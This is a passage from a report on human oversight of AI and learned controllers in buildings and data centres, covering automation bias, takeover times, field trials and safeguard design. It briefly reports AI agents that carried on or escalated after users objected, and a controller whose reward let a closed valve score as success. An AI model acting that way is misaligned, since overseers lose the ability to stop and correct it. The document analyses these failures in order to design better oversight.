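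The ratio of false alarms to fires does not measure how often detectors are wrong. Many fires are outdoors or in vehicles, where no building alarm would sound, and many false alarms end without a call to the fire service. The ratio can also change without any change in detectors, because the number of fires varies. *Detailed analysis of fires and response times to fires*, from the housing ministry (MHCLG), shows that fires rose 19% in the year to March 2026.

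Suppose an owner put the filter from the example on the fire alarms of 1,000 buildings, each with 12 false alarms a year and one real fire in 20 years. Each year, the filter would prevent 10,800 false alarms and hide, on average, one real fire. That could look worthwhile if the owner counted only lost working hours. The filter could also be defended on safety grounds, because people who have evacuated for 12 false alarms may be slow to leave when the fire is real.

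But when one person ignores a fire alarm, others can still hear it. A filter between the detector and the panel can suppress the alarm for everyone, including people who are asleep. It can also block the signal that starts smoke control, recalls the lifts and releases the exit doors. The filter would be a poor safety component, because a 2% miss rate is a probability of failure on demand of 0.02, more than four times that of the yearly-tested interlock in the earlier calculation.

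Owners can reduce false fire alarms without hiding real ones. For example, if steam from a shower room sets off a nearby detector every week, the detector needs to be moved or replaced with a type that steam doesn't trigger. AI can help find such detectors by searching the alarm log, and it doesn't need a connection to the fire panel that would let it silence alarms.

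## Experiments on people who supervise automation

An operator who responds to an alarm still has to work out what is wrong, decide whether to trust the software, and take control without making the problem worse. Psychologists studied how well people do this long before AI agents controlled buildings. Their subjects were mostly pilots, plant operators and students, and the automation was simpler than an LLM agent, but the task was much the same. The subjects had to supervise a machine that was nearly always right and intervene when it was wrong.

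### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a plant can make the operator's remaining tasks more difficult. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest. The operator then has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Taking over from automation requires skill that fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it swing above and below the target. After a long period of only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like a novice and be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from a clumsy correction.

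Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people acquire it by running the plant and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on what they had learned as manual operators, and that their successors would never have that experience. A takeover also depends on knowing the plant's current state. Manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator who has to act suddenly doesn't have that time.

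People can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens, so an alarm has to monitor the system, and someone has to notice if the alarm breaks. The operator also can't check each of the computer's decisions in real time if the owner installed the computer because it decides faster and considers more factors than a person can.

Operators take over when the plant is behaving abnormally and the job requires more skill than usual, but automation has left them out of practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in operator training.

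Fine manual skill probably matters less in buildings than in the process plants Bainbridge had in mind, because a building operator usually takes over by typing a setpoint or switching a pump to hand mode. The unsuccessful first repairs at the Aurora data centre suggest that knowing how the equipment will respond matters just as much in buildings.

### Taking over after a failure

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris tested how people take over when automation fails. Students did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, and had to continue after it failed. Slower decisions after the failure were associated with poor situation awareness, or grasp of what was happening. Students who had kept more control over the decisions lost less of that awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the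 most likely cause of the loss was a shift from active to passive thinking. A building operator choosing a chilled-water setpoint has to consider which rooms are warm and how hard the pumps are working, but can approve an agent's choice without considering either.

Later experiments compared different degrees of automation (DOA). In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) defend their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 such experiments. They call its main result the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. More automation went with better routine performance (a rank correlation of +0.51, on a scale from −1 to +1) and worse performance after the automation failed (−0.34).

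The harm was greatest when the automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action. For that change, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90, although the figure appears to come from only two experiments. If the result holds, software that forecasts the effects of several setpoints leaves an operator better prepared for a failure than software that picks one.

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students as participants. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) instead tested expert operators in a full simulator of a nuclear control room. The crews ran test procedures on a pressure relief system, and the experiment compared manual work with three degrees of automation. More automation did not worsen the crews' handling of a fault, and it improved their scores on one measure of situation awareness.

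Wickens and colleagues replied that the fault was a valve that failed to close, and that the software kept working. They also thought that eight crews per condition might be too few, and noted that the operators' ratings agreed with the lumberjack effect. The point about the valve is the strongest, but it makes the result more useful for buildings, where equipment often fails. Automation may well help operators deal with a stuck valve and still leave them unprepared for a failure of the automation itself. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for real workplaces.

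### Following wrong advice and missing silent faults

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on software's prompts, or on its silence, instead of checking other evidence. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes the best-known experiment on it, published by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in 1999. Eighty students did a simplified flying task, keeping a marker on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the aid was not completely reliable but the gauges were.

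Out of 100 events, the aid was correct on 88, silent on six and wrong on six.

| Average correct responses | With aid | Without aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events the aid got right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 events where it was silent or wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

When the aid was silent, students who had it missed 41% of events, compared with 3% for students without it. They followed its wrong prompts 65% of the time, although a correct gauge or map was on the same screen. They did this even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when it was right 94% of the time.

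The aid still improved the total score. If people behaved the same way at other error rates, and every mistake were equally serious, the aid would stop helping once it was silent or wrong on about 20% of events. In the experiment, it was silent or wrong on 12%. At that rate, the benefit disappears if a mistake on one of those events is more than about 1.8 times as harmful as an ordinary mistake. A failed chiller is far more than 1.8 times as harmful as a warm meeting room, so average accuracy is a poor guide to whether such an aid makes a building safer.

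The participants were students earning course credit, who had nothing to lose, and their aid failed on 12 events in 100, far more than most owners would accept. But professional pilots made the same kind of mistake in a simulator. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reports that virtually all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message, although five other fire indicators were available. Afterwards they said the message alone would not have been enough evidence. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review, found that both experts and novices become complacent, especially when other tasks compete for their attention.

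Recent work on AI agents has produced similar findings. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was either correct, defective but able to pass the automatic checks, or defective in a way that made the checks fail. Participants readily caught the defects that failed the checks but often missed those that passed, while feeling highly confident. Some made only general checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it. In earlier interviews for the same project, one user reported becoming "mindless" once they knew the agent was doing a good job.

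A building agent could easily make a silent mistake of this kind, for example by lowering the airflow to the wrong floor. The BMS would accept the command, every value would be within its limits, and the agent would report success. The operator would have to check the temperatures on both floors to find the error. Code is easier to test than a building, so operators might do worse than these programmers, although occupants do eventually complain about stuffy rooms.

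There is far less evidence from energy operations. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes AI decision support in power-grid control rooms as being at an early stage. Its example, GridOptions, offers operators several plans for relieving an overloaded line and lets them choose, which fits what the meta-analysis found. Even experiments set in control rooms often rely on students. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) divided 92 people, most of them master's students, among four levels of support in a simulated formaldehyde plant. The highest level included AI advice.

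### Approving, watching and auditing

A person can supervise an agent by approving each action, by watching with the power to stop it, or by auditing its work afterwards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls these roles in the loop, on the loop and over the loop. It wrongly describes Skitka's student participants as flight crews, but it rightly warns that approval turns into rubber-stamping under a heavy workload. A learned controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. A person who spent one minute checking each decision would need almost five hours, and would find nothing wrong with most of them.

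Approval therefore suits commands that are rare and hard to undo, such as changing a door schedule. Even then, the operator needs evidence from outside the agent, because the students who followed wrong prompts could have refused them. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites an argument that effective oversight requires power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. A night guard who has a stop button but can't see what the plant is doing lacks the relevant information.

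Watching takes less work per action, but Bainbridge's half-hour limit applies to it, and the stop control has to work. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classified 695 incidents involving AI agents. In 60 of them, people had no real chance to stop the action before it took effect. In another 42, someone recognised the problem and tried to stop the agent or hand over to a person, but did not regain control. In 25 of those 42, the agent carried on or escalated after the user objected. The incidents come from many kinds of software, and nobody knows how many objections worked, so these numbers are not failure rates. They are still a good reason to keep the stop control separate from the conversation with the agent. An operator should be able to cut off the agent's write access without relying on the model to comply.

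Auditing can reveal patterns that people would miss when approving actions one at a time, such as a floor that the agent overcools every night, but it comes too late to prevent irreversible harm. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs can't reliably catch agents' errors and that people need to supervise agents as they work. That argument is persuasive for doors and boilers. For energy settings, a weekly audit of temperatures and power use is probably a better use of an operator's time than watching the screen.

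A site can combine these methods. In the air traffic control example in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), front-line controllers can override the software immediately, while supervisors monitor how the software and the staff perform over a whole shift. In a building, a duty operator could do the first job and an energy manager the second.

### How long a takeover takes

A human override works only if

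notice + understand + act + recover < time until harm

where "recover" is the time the building takes to respond. Suppose cooling fails in an office at 22°C, the air warms by 2°C an hour, and the owner wants to keep it below 28°C. That leaves three hours. If an alarm sounds at 24°C, one hour has gone. The operator then takes 20 minutes to reach a screen, 30 to find the cause and five to correct it, and the room needs another 30 to stop warming. The total is 2 hours 25 minutes, so the takeover succeeds. If the alarm sounds at 26°C instead, the total is 3 hours 25 minutes and it fails. Setting the alarm earlier gains an hour, far more than the operator could gain by hurrying.

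A stairwell filling with smoke may leave an operator only a few minutes to respond, so even one who noticed immediately could not first spend a quarter of an hour getting a feel for the system. Bainbridge's rule is that people can handle a shutdown manually if the process can wait several minutes while they work out what is happening. If a failure develops within seconds and without warning, the response has to be automatic. If that response cannot be made reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built.

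Between these cases, operators can sometimes gain time by using a response they have practised until it needs little thought. The drills at Google's London data centre are meant to build such responses. The 15 to 30 minutes in Bainbridge's paper is how long before their shifts operators arrived, not a measured takeover time.

### Operators who switch off good automation

People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting automation that works. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. They may have done this partly because watching is boring but carries a lot of responsibility, while running the plant by hand maintains an operator's skill and status. Another study Bainbridge cites found that people left most of the work to the computer when the workload was light but overrode it much more often when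 the workload was heavy.

That pattern is unfortunate because help is often most useful under heavy load. In Skitka's task, switching off the aid would have led to about five fewer correct responses in every 100. An operator who remembers the day the AI overheated a conference may not notice the many days it saved energy.

A building can also stay in manual control because someone forgot to remove an override, as happened with the chilled-water valve in the field test by Granderson and colleagues. A reminder or an expiry time will clear a forgotten override, but an operator who distrusts the AI will override it again. The owner should ask that operator why, because the operator may have noticed a fault that the software's developers missed.

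Bainbridge describes an experiment in which operators performed worse with a computer's help, because they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. If staff redo every calculation the AI makes, the building's owner should either give the AI more authority over low-risk settings or remove it.

### Which remedies work

Telling people to check has a poor record. In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka found that neither adding "verify" to every prompt nor telling students in training that they must verify made a difference. Adding a second person didn't help either, although that person was also doing arithmetic, much as a real colleague would have other work. Bainbridge had similarly pointed out that people can write numbers in a logbook without noticing what they are. An "I have checked this" box beside the approve button is likely to be just as ineffective.

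Explaining the bias worked better. Students whose training described both kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong prompts, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. But the explanation did not reduce the number of events they missed when the aid was silent. That makes sense, because people have no prompt to be suspicious of when the aid is silent. For silent failures, an alarm that doesn't depend on the AI is a better remedy than training.

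Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that imposing accountability on professional pilots had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Some pilots also wrongly remembered seeing cues they had expected, so after an incident investigators should trust the BMS log over an operator's memory. Alberdi (2009) warns that calling a problem "over-reliance" encourages managers to choose training or new procedures, which don't address every cause.

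Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that operators benefited from seeing what automation was doing when it controlled individual components. They could not repeat the result for automation that carried out whole procedures, and they advise caution about software that works like an agent. An LLM agent's explanation of its actions may also be plausible but false. A plain display of the agent's last ten commands, with the readings before and after each one, is less likely to be wrong.

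Some designers prefer to limit the operator's choices. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which a simulated AI greys out the options it classifies as unsafe, and examines whether people can still be responsible for what they choose. The simulated AI is always correct, but a real one might grey out the right action, much as the controller in London blocked the right command.

The evidence for intermediate automation, which leaves some decisions to the person, is weaker than its popularity suggests. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) tested ten levels of automation with 30 students, who had to clear boxes moving across a screen. Students cleared the most boxes when they chose the strategy and the computer helped carry it out. They did worse when they worked out the strategy with the computer, which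 is roughly how people use a chatbot.

The trials also returned the students to manual control without warning. For the journal version, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), the 2014 meta-analysis found almost no correlation between the degree of automation and performance after these failures. This doesn't rule out a benefit from intermediate levels, because a correlation near zero could hide a peak in the middle. Across all 18 experiments, though, it found no level of automation that improved routine work without worsening performance when the automation failed. Owners have to decide whether routine performance or performance after a failure matters more for each piece of equipment. Routine performance surely matters more for a fan schedule, while performance after a failure matters more for a boiler.

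Drills and periods of manual control address the loss of skill that Bainbridge described, but none of these experiments tested whether they improve takeovers in a working plant. The 2010 review found that simple practice does not cure complacency, so an owner should expect drills to make operators better at taking over, but not quicker to notice when they need to. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or a simulator where that isn't practical. A very simple simulator can teach operators how a plant behaves, but they need a realistic one to practice fast reactions. No simulator can include faults that nobody has thought of, so training should also cover general ways to diagnose problems.

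Bainbridge advised against deliberately causing computer failures to keep people alert, because operators would then stop trusting the system. Owners who test staff with such faults should therefore tell them afterwards which faults were tests.

In most buildings, operators can practise on the real equipment, because the systems that keep occupants comfortable tolerate small mistakes. An operator could switch one air handler to manual for a morning each month, choose its settings and then return it to the AI. The owner should time both handovers and schedule practice in different seasons, since an operator who has only practised in April may not know how the plant behaves on the hottest day of the year.

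## Field trials of learned controllers

Few learned controllers have run a real building. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites a review by Wang and Hong in which only 11% of the studies on reinforcement learning for building control had applied it in a real building. Most of the research stays in simulation, where mistakes do no physical harm and sensors drift only if someone programs them to. In the trials in working plants, engineers had to build extensive safeguards around the learning software to keep it within limits.

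### Google's eight safeguards

When Google moved from AI recommendations to direct AI control of its data-centre cooling, Gamble and Gao listed eight safeguards:

1. Uncertainty estimates. The AI calculates its confidence in each possible action and discards those with low confidence.
2. Two-layer checking. The AI's choice must pass a list of limits that the operators defined, and the control system at the data centre then checks it against its own limits.
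3. Constant communication between the cloud-based AI and the plant.
4. Continuous monitoring for violations of the safety limits.
5. An automatic switch to a neutral state if the AI violates one.
6. Smooth handover, so that the switch causes no sudden changes.
7. Conventional rules as the fallback controller.
8. A human override that is always available and supersedes any AI action.

The local check is probably the most valuable of these, because it still works after a bad update to the cloud software. Gamble and Gao don't say whether the two layers use separate sensors. If the layers share sensors, one false reading can pass both checks, much as the backup controller at Google's London site repeated the main controller's mistake.

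Google also kept the AI within a narrower operating range than the plant allowed, accepting smaller savings. Even so, the improvement in cooling efficiency over the historical baseline grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. Part of that growth may be seasonal, since one operator said the AI used winter conditions to make colder water. Google planned to widen the range as the technology matured. An owner who does the same should treat each widening as a new trial, because the AI will have little data on the newly allowed settings.

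Later publications add little about how these safeguards performed. *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control* (Lu, Ryu and colleagues, 2018) describes software that learned within hours to regulate temperature and airflow on a Google server floor. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports that this work cut costs by 17.9%. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) says the industry's best-known benchmark is still Google's 2016 figure of up to 40% less cooling energy, and adds that such figures are not always comparable.

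There is some doubt about what kind of AI the data-centre system uses. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, won't count it as reinforcement learning without a public primary source. Luo and colleagues, several of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, call their own reinforcement-learning algorithm similar to the one in the data centres, which seems like sufficient evidence. The more serious gap is that neither Luo and colleagues nor Gamble and Gao say how often the data-centre AI switched to its neutral state or an operator overrode it.

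### The trial at Trane's two sites

In Luo and colleagues' trials with Trane, the AI set 12 outputs every five minutes and had to keep 24 readings within limits. Each trial lasted about three months, and control alternated daily between the AI and the site's existing rules. They compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The AI used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

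The comparison was fairly strict because engineers had tuned the existing rules beforehand. But the trials ran between the warm and cool seasons, so they included relatively few hotter days with higher loads. Savings shrank on those days, when the equipment was near full capacity and the AI had fewer choices. Such days also leave the least spare capacity to compensate for a bad command.

Daily alternation exercised the fallback controller every other day, so a broken fallback would have shown up within 48 hours. Once the AI runs continuously, the fallback may sit unused for a year and fail when someone needs it. Alternation can also hide slow problems. If the AI let humidity build up over a week, for instance, the old rules would correct it every second day.

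### The margin for uncertainty

The controller kept a candidate action only if μ + ασ ≤ u, meaning that the predicted value plus a margin for uncertainty had to stay under the limit. Suppose the water supplied to a building must not exceed 8°C. The networks' average forecast for one candidate is 7.5°C, their forecasts have a spread of σ = 0.4°C, and α is 2. Then

7.5 + 2 × 0.4 = 8.3

which is over 8, so the software rejects the action even though its best guess is within the limit.

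The choice of α can determine whether an action passes. Luo and colleagues used α = 1, which would give 7.9 and let the same action through. More data can have the same effect as a smaller α. If it brought the networks into closer agreement and σ fell to 0.2, the action would pass even with α = 2. The filter is therefore strictest, as it should be, when the controller is new to a plant.

This action would have about an 11% chance of exceeding the limit if σ measured the true forecasting error and errors followed a bell curve. That figure understates the risk because σ measures only the disagreement among ten networks trained on the same data. If a thermometer reads low, all ten may make the same wrong prediction, and σ would be small despite the error.

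Searching for the action that uses the least energy makes this worse. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 candidates would make the water too warm, and forecast errors let 1% of them pass. Only ten bad candidates remain, but they may rank near the top of the list because warmer water usually takes less energy to produce. The software is then much more likely to choose one than their number suggests. A larger α reduces the problem but also reduces the savings somewhat. A hardware interlock that doesn't use the forecast protects against the bad actions that still pass.

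### Limits on commands and limits on temperatures

Software can guarantee that its own commands stay within limits, but it can't guarantee the same for future temperatures, because the forecast may be wrong. One of the chiller setpoints in the trial had a range of 40 to 52°F (about 4 to 11°C), and the controller could not set it to 53°F, even to save energy.

Even guaranteed limits depend on someone writing them correctly. Luo and colleagues found that some sensors used different units from the constants in the limits. A check that compares a Celsius reading with a Fahrenheit limit runs without error but provides no protection. Some limits also depended on one another in complicated ways, and at times no action satisfied all of them.

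The forecast also covered only the next 15 minutes. That is long enough for controlling a pump, which responds within minutes, but the plant's rules allowed a chiller to turn on and off no more than once every two hours. Before switching one off, the controller would have needed to predict whether the remaining chillers could meet the cooling demand for the next two hours. The engineers moved this decision from the learned model to a set of rules based on experience and past data. This was sensible, because a model should not make decisions whose effects last longer than its forecast.

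Safe reinforcement learning refers to methods for keeping such software within limits. In *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2024) contrast two kinds of methods. One adds a penalty to the software's score when it violates a limit, while the other changes how the software learns, or blocks and corrects its actions. A penalty only discourages violations, because a large enough saving can outweigh it. Some of the stronger methods can guarantee in theory that the software stays within a limit, but Su and colleagues warn that the guarantee may fail in practice because the model differs from the real system.

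Some evidence suggests that blocking works better. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, describes a cooling controller that first learned to imitate existing control and then had its actions corrected before they took effect. It had far fewer temperature violations than a controller that relied on a penalty in its score, and still saved substantial power. The review also reports that evidence from deployments has not kept up with the algorithms.

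### Violations, adjustments and handovers

The AI at Trane's sites broke some of its limits on temperature and other readings. Luo and colleagues report that it met them most of the time, about as often as the existing control rules did. They averaged each limit's results over a whole trial, so the averages don't show how long any one violation lasted. If the AI ran for 45 days and met a limit 99% of the time, it spent about 11 hours outside it. That could be 130 harmless five-minute violations or a single serious one that lasted all night.

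Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them, and the engineers worked with Trane to loosen them. When they compared the AI's decisions with those of the old rules, they found several times that the old rules had produced actions the AI was not allowed to take. Loosening a limit during a trial is a concern because it can reduce violations without making the plant any safer. Here it was probably justified, because the facility managers had never before needed to write their limits as formulas. An owner could avoid much of this by testing the proposed limits against a year of past operation before the AI starts, and should log every later change with the name of the person who approved it.

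The BMS did not act on the AI's recommendations until an operator flipped a switch. Control could return to the old rules automatically if the AI broke a limit by more than the tolerable amount or produced no action. The developers and Trane could each also switch the AI off if they disliked its recommendations, and Trane then had to flip the switch again before the AI could resume.

Making AI control easy to leave and harder to resume is good design, because the reason for an exit may still be present. Luo and colleagues mention that the AI was "kicked out" at times and that some exits led them to faults in the data. They don't report how many exits occurred, how long each lasted or how many were initiated by people. A table of exits by cause would have been more useful to an owner than a more precise savings figure.

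### Trials published in 2025 and 2026

Developers have generally become more cautious about letting controllers learn on live equipment. Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) explains that the company trained its controller offline because learning online might breach service requirements or make temperatures unsafe. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling, outlines a progression from simulation to a small test rig, then to shadow mode (the software records the actions it would take but does not carry them out), and only then to supervised control of less critical equipment.

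*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the longest recent trial in a working plant. A controller trained entirely on past records was tested for more than 2,000 hours during 2024 in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China. The operator first let it run four of the 11 cooling units in a room, then six, then all of them. The controller cut the cooling units' energy use relative to the servers' energy use by 14% to 21%, with no temperature violations.

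Those savings cover the fans and other equipment in the cooling units but not the chillers that supply their cold water. The controller tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly more, which may have shifted some of the work to the chillers. In one room, the units' average power fell from about 24 kW to 20 kW, while the servers drew about 550 kW. The evidence on safety is also limited. In a 14-day run, the AI controlled only four units, so conventional controllers on the others could make up for a mistake. The longest listed run with every unit under AI control lasted about 55 hours. The main text does not report how often operators overrode the controller.

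Learned controllers have been tested even less in homes. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, found only 43 days of published residential trials before their own. They let a learned controller set the thermostat of an occupied house in Indiana from 23 January to 23 February 2025. It cut the heat pump's energy use by an estimated 20.9%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.6% to 38.4%.

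Much of that saving came from keeping the house colder. The average indoor temperature was 18.3°C, while the occupants' preferred settings averaged 19.5°C. After adjusting for indoor temperature, the saving was 8.0%. Occupants reported discomfort three times. The first report came on the second day, when the house became quite cold. The other two came later, when the house was at exactly the 18°C they had asked for, so meeting the requested temperature did not always keep them comfortable.

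The analysis kept only 23 days, excluding those with communication problems or less than 20 hours of operation. This is reasonable for estimating savings, but it removes the days most useful for studying lost control. Mulayim and colleagues also cite a trial in a commercial test building where failures often came from communication errors rather than the control algorithms.

*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller that has run in shadow mode on 104 air-conditioning units in a hotel since 19 September 2026. It recommends positions for the chilled-water valves but has never moved one. Once it controls the valves, fixed code will limit each valve to ten percentage points of movement every five minutes. The system will also return a unit to shadow mode if the unit's measured violation rate reaches 60%. That threshold seems far too loose, because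 a controller that was outside its limits half the time would keep control of the unit.

| Trial | Plant | Time under AI control | Energy saving | Record of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Two chiller plants | Alternate days for about three months each | 9% and 13% | Exits not counted |
| Zhan and colleagues | Two server rooms | Over 2,000 hours | 14–21%, cooling units only | No temperature violations |
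| Mulayim and colleagues | One house | One month | 20.9%, or 8.0% at equal indoor temperature | Three discomfort reports |
| Ali and colleagues | One hotel | None, shadow mode only | Not yet measured | No live commands |

In the hotel, shadow mode revealed that the controller's advice for one class of unit swung between fully open and fully closed, and that the fans were off in 23% of cycles, although the training data had shown them as always on. Tests also caught an error in which 78 of the 104 units showed the AI as active while the software was withholding its commands. An operator who believed that display could have blamed the AI for a hot room it had not affected, or switched it off and expected a change. A status light should be based on the command the equipment is following, not on the AI software's own status report.

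Shadow mode can't show how a plant would respond to the AI, because the plant is responding to someone else's commands. Ali and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and plan a live pilot on alternate days. They also plan to add a language model that would report on the system but not command valves.

### Drift and sensor faults

A learned controller is built on the assumption that the plant will keep behaving as it did in the training data. Chillers lose efficiency over months or years as scale and dirt build up inside them, then improve at once when someone cleans them. During their trials, Luo and colleagues also had to cope with several revisions to the software that passed the AI's commands to the equipment. They retrained the model every day, which helps it keep up with such changes but also means that the controller in use is not exactly the one an owner tested a month earlier.

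Sensors drift, and a controller can learn to compensate. At one site, a chiller's thermometer read 2°F higher than the thermometer on the main supply pipe. The supply limit was 45°F, so the AI learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which would make the main thermometer read 45°F. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, and it saved energy.

The AI's 47°F setpoint was safe only if the main thermometer was the accurate one. If the chiller's thermometer was right, the water was at 47°F and the AI was breaking the limit without any screen showing it. Correcting the chiller's thermometer could also have caused a problem, because the same setpoint would then have produced water at 47°F until the model learned otherwise. After any recalibration, an owner should run the fallback controller or keep the AI in shadow mode until its forecasts match the readings again.

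Other faults in the Trane data included missing values, sudden jumps, impossible readings and sensors stuck on one number. Automatic checks caught many of them, and the software filled short gaps with recent values. People found others only by watching the AI closely or by asking why it had lost control. A stuck sensor is especially hard to detect because its value is plausible. Filling gaps can similarly hide a dead thermometer, because the controller keeps running on old readings. The BMS should raise an alarm once the software has filled in the same reading for more than a few cycles.

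Ali and colleagues designed a temperature forecaster that learns from every new reading, with five checks to protect the model. The checks replace missing values, restrict temperatures to a physical range, remove invalid numbers, limit how much any one reading can change the model, and prevent a damaged or mismatched model from loading. In a replay of hotel data, the forecasts recovered from three sudden spikes of 3 to 5°C within nine cycles, or 45 minutes.

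These checks work well against a spike because accurate readings soon follow and correct the model. Slow drift is harder to catch. If a thermometer's error grows upwards by a tenth of a degree each week, its readings stay within the physical range, and each one skews the model in the same direction. The best defence is a comparison that the learning software can't influence, such as one between two sensors on the same pipe, or a technician's check with a handheld thermometer twice a year.

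Some model errors have nothing to do with sensors. In the Indiana house, the learned model came to imply that sunshine cooled the building, and it gave the heat pump's energy use a weight of zero. The controller still saved energy and mostly behaved sensibly, so its performance would not have revealed the problem. An early model for the hotels had a related error. It had learned that valves open when rooms are hot, instead of learning that opening a valve cools the room. Luo and colleagues tested for such errors by changing one setting in the model at a time and checking whether the predicted effect matched what engineers expected. A vendor should be able to show an owner the results of such a test for every new version.

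### What the score leaves out

Training improves whatever the score measures, and anything missing from both the score and the limits can get worse without the software detecting it. Ali and colleagues found that when they rewarded unusually low energy use, a closed valve could score as a success while comfort collapsed. They removed that reward and kept the penalty for high use.

The score at Trane's sites measured only energy use. Limits covered comfort and wear, with wear limited by a rule on how often a chiller could start. A limit is cruder than a penalty in the score. If the old rules started a chiller twice a day, a controller that started it 12 times a day would wear it out much faster while still obeying a two-hour minimum between starts. Ali and colleagues penalize valve movement in the score, which discourages needless adjustments even when they are allowed.

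Neither score includes air quality. This omission matters most for software that controls ventilation, but it also matters for software that controls only cooling. A cooling coil also dries the air, so warmer water or a closed valve can leave a building damp even at a normal temperature. A controller that ran the outdoor-air dampers and was trained only on energy and temperature would learn to close them on the hottest days, because cooling outdoor air takes a lot of energy. People complain about heat within an hour or so but take much longer to connect a headache with stale air.

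The AI's commands should therefore be held to a minimum flow of outdoor air that it can't change. Owners should also ask for data on humidity, carbon dioxide, equipment starts and complaints alongside the energy figures. The cost of replacing a chiller early can cancel out the energy savings.

### Why short trials reveal little about rare failures

Two thousand hours without a temperature violation is weaker evidence than it sounds. At one decision every five minutes, that is 24,000 decisions in a row, but they are not independent, because a controller that copes with a mild afternoon at 2:00 will almost certainly cope at 2:05.

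Time is a better measure. If failures happen at a constant average rate and none occurs in T years, the owner can be 95% confident that

failures per year < 3/T

The trial's 2,000 hours equal 0.23 years, so it rules out only failure rates above about 13 a year. Showing that a controller fails less than once in ten years would take 30 years of operation without a failure. An owner could accumulate that in three months across 120 buildings, but the controller would not be tested in the other three seasons, and one faulty update could affect every building at once.

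The constant failure rate is itself an optimistic assumption, because serious failures tend to occur in rare conditions, such as a heatwave, a voltage dip or a technician working on the backup plant. A spring trial may include none of these, however many buildings take part. Researchers can also accidentally remove evidence of failures when they pause a trial or discard days with communication faults.

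Owners can still learn a good deal from a three-month trial by tracking smaller, more frequent signs of trouble, such as safety interlock trips, time spent close to a limit, actions the local system rejected, and exits from AI control. An increase in any of these compared with the old rules gives owners a warning long before the first serious failure.

Field trials can also create some of the rare conditions deliberately. On a mild day, with staff standing by, an engineer could disconnect a temperature sensor, freeze another at a plausible value, and cut the link to the cloud. Each test takes an hour or two and shows whether the AI detects the fault, whether the fallback controller takes over, and whether the operator can tell from the screen if the AI or the fallback is running the plant.

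## Trials of language-model agents in building control

Learned controllers have run chiller plants and server rooms for months, but few researchers have tried language models in real buildings. Of the 66 studies that Neubauer and colleagues reviewed, only four reached the pilot stage, meaning a short deployment in a real building with measured results. None reported sustained use in routine operation. Two of the four describe the same trial in an office in Yokohama, Japan, so there were only three deployments.

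Almost half of the studies (32) use language models to help engineers write energy simulations of buildings. An engineer can catch a bad simulation before anyone relies on it, but a bad control command directly affects equipment and occupants. Only 15 studies deal with control, and 12 of those were done entirely in simulation. Liu and colleagues called their work on a hospital's chillers a field study, but the reviewers noticed that its methods section describes a simulation calibrated to the plant.

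### How the review judged readiness

Neubauer and colleagues gave each study one of three grades. "Ready-now" required repeated or sustained use in normal operation, under human oversight, with the model not allowed to act alone on anything safety-critical. "Near-term" meant that a study had shown the tool could do its intended job, but the tool still needed more field tests, integration work or clearer rules on responsibility. Everything else was "research-only". They graded no studies ready-now, three near-term and 63 research-only.

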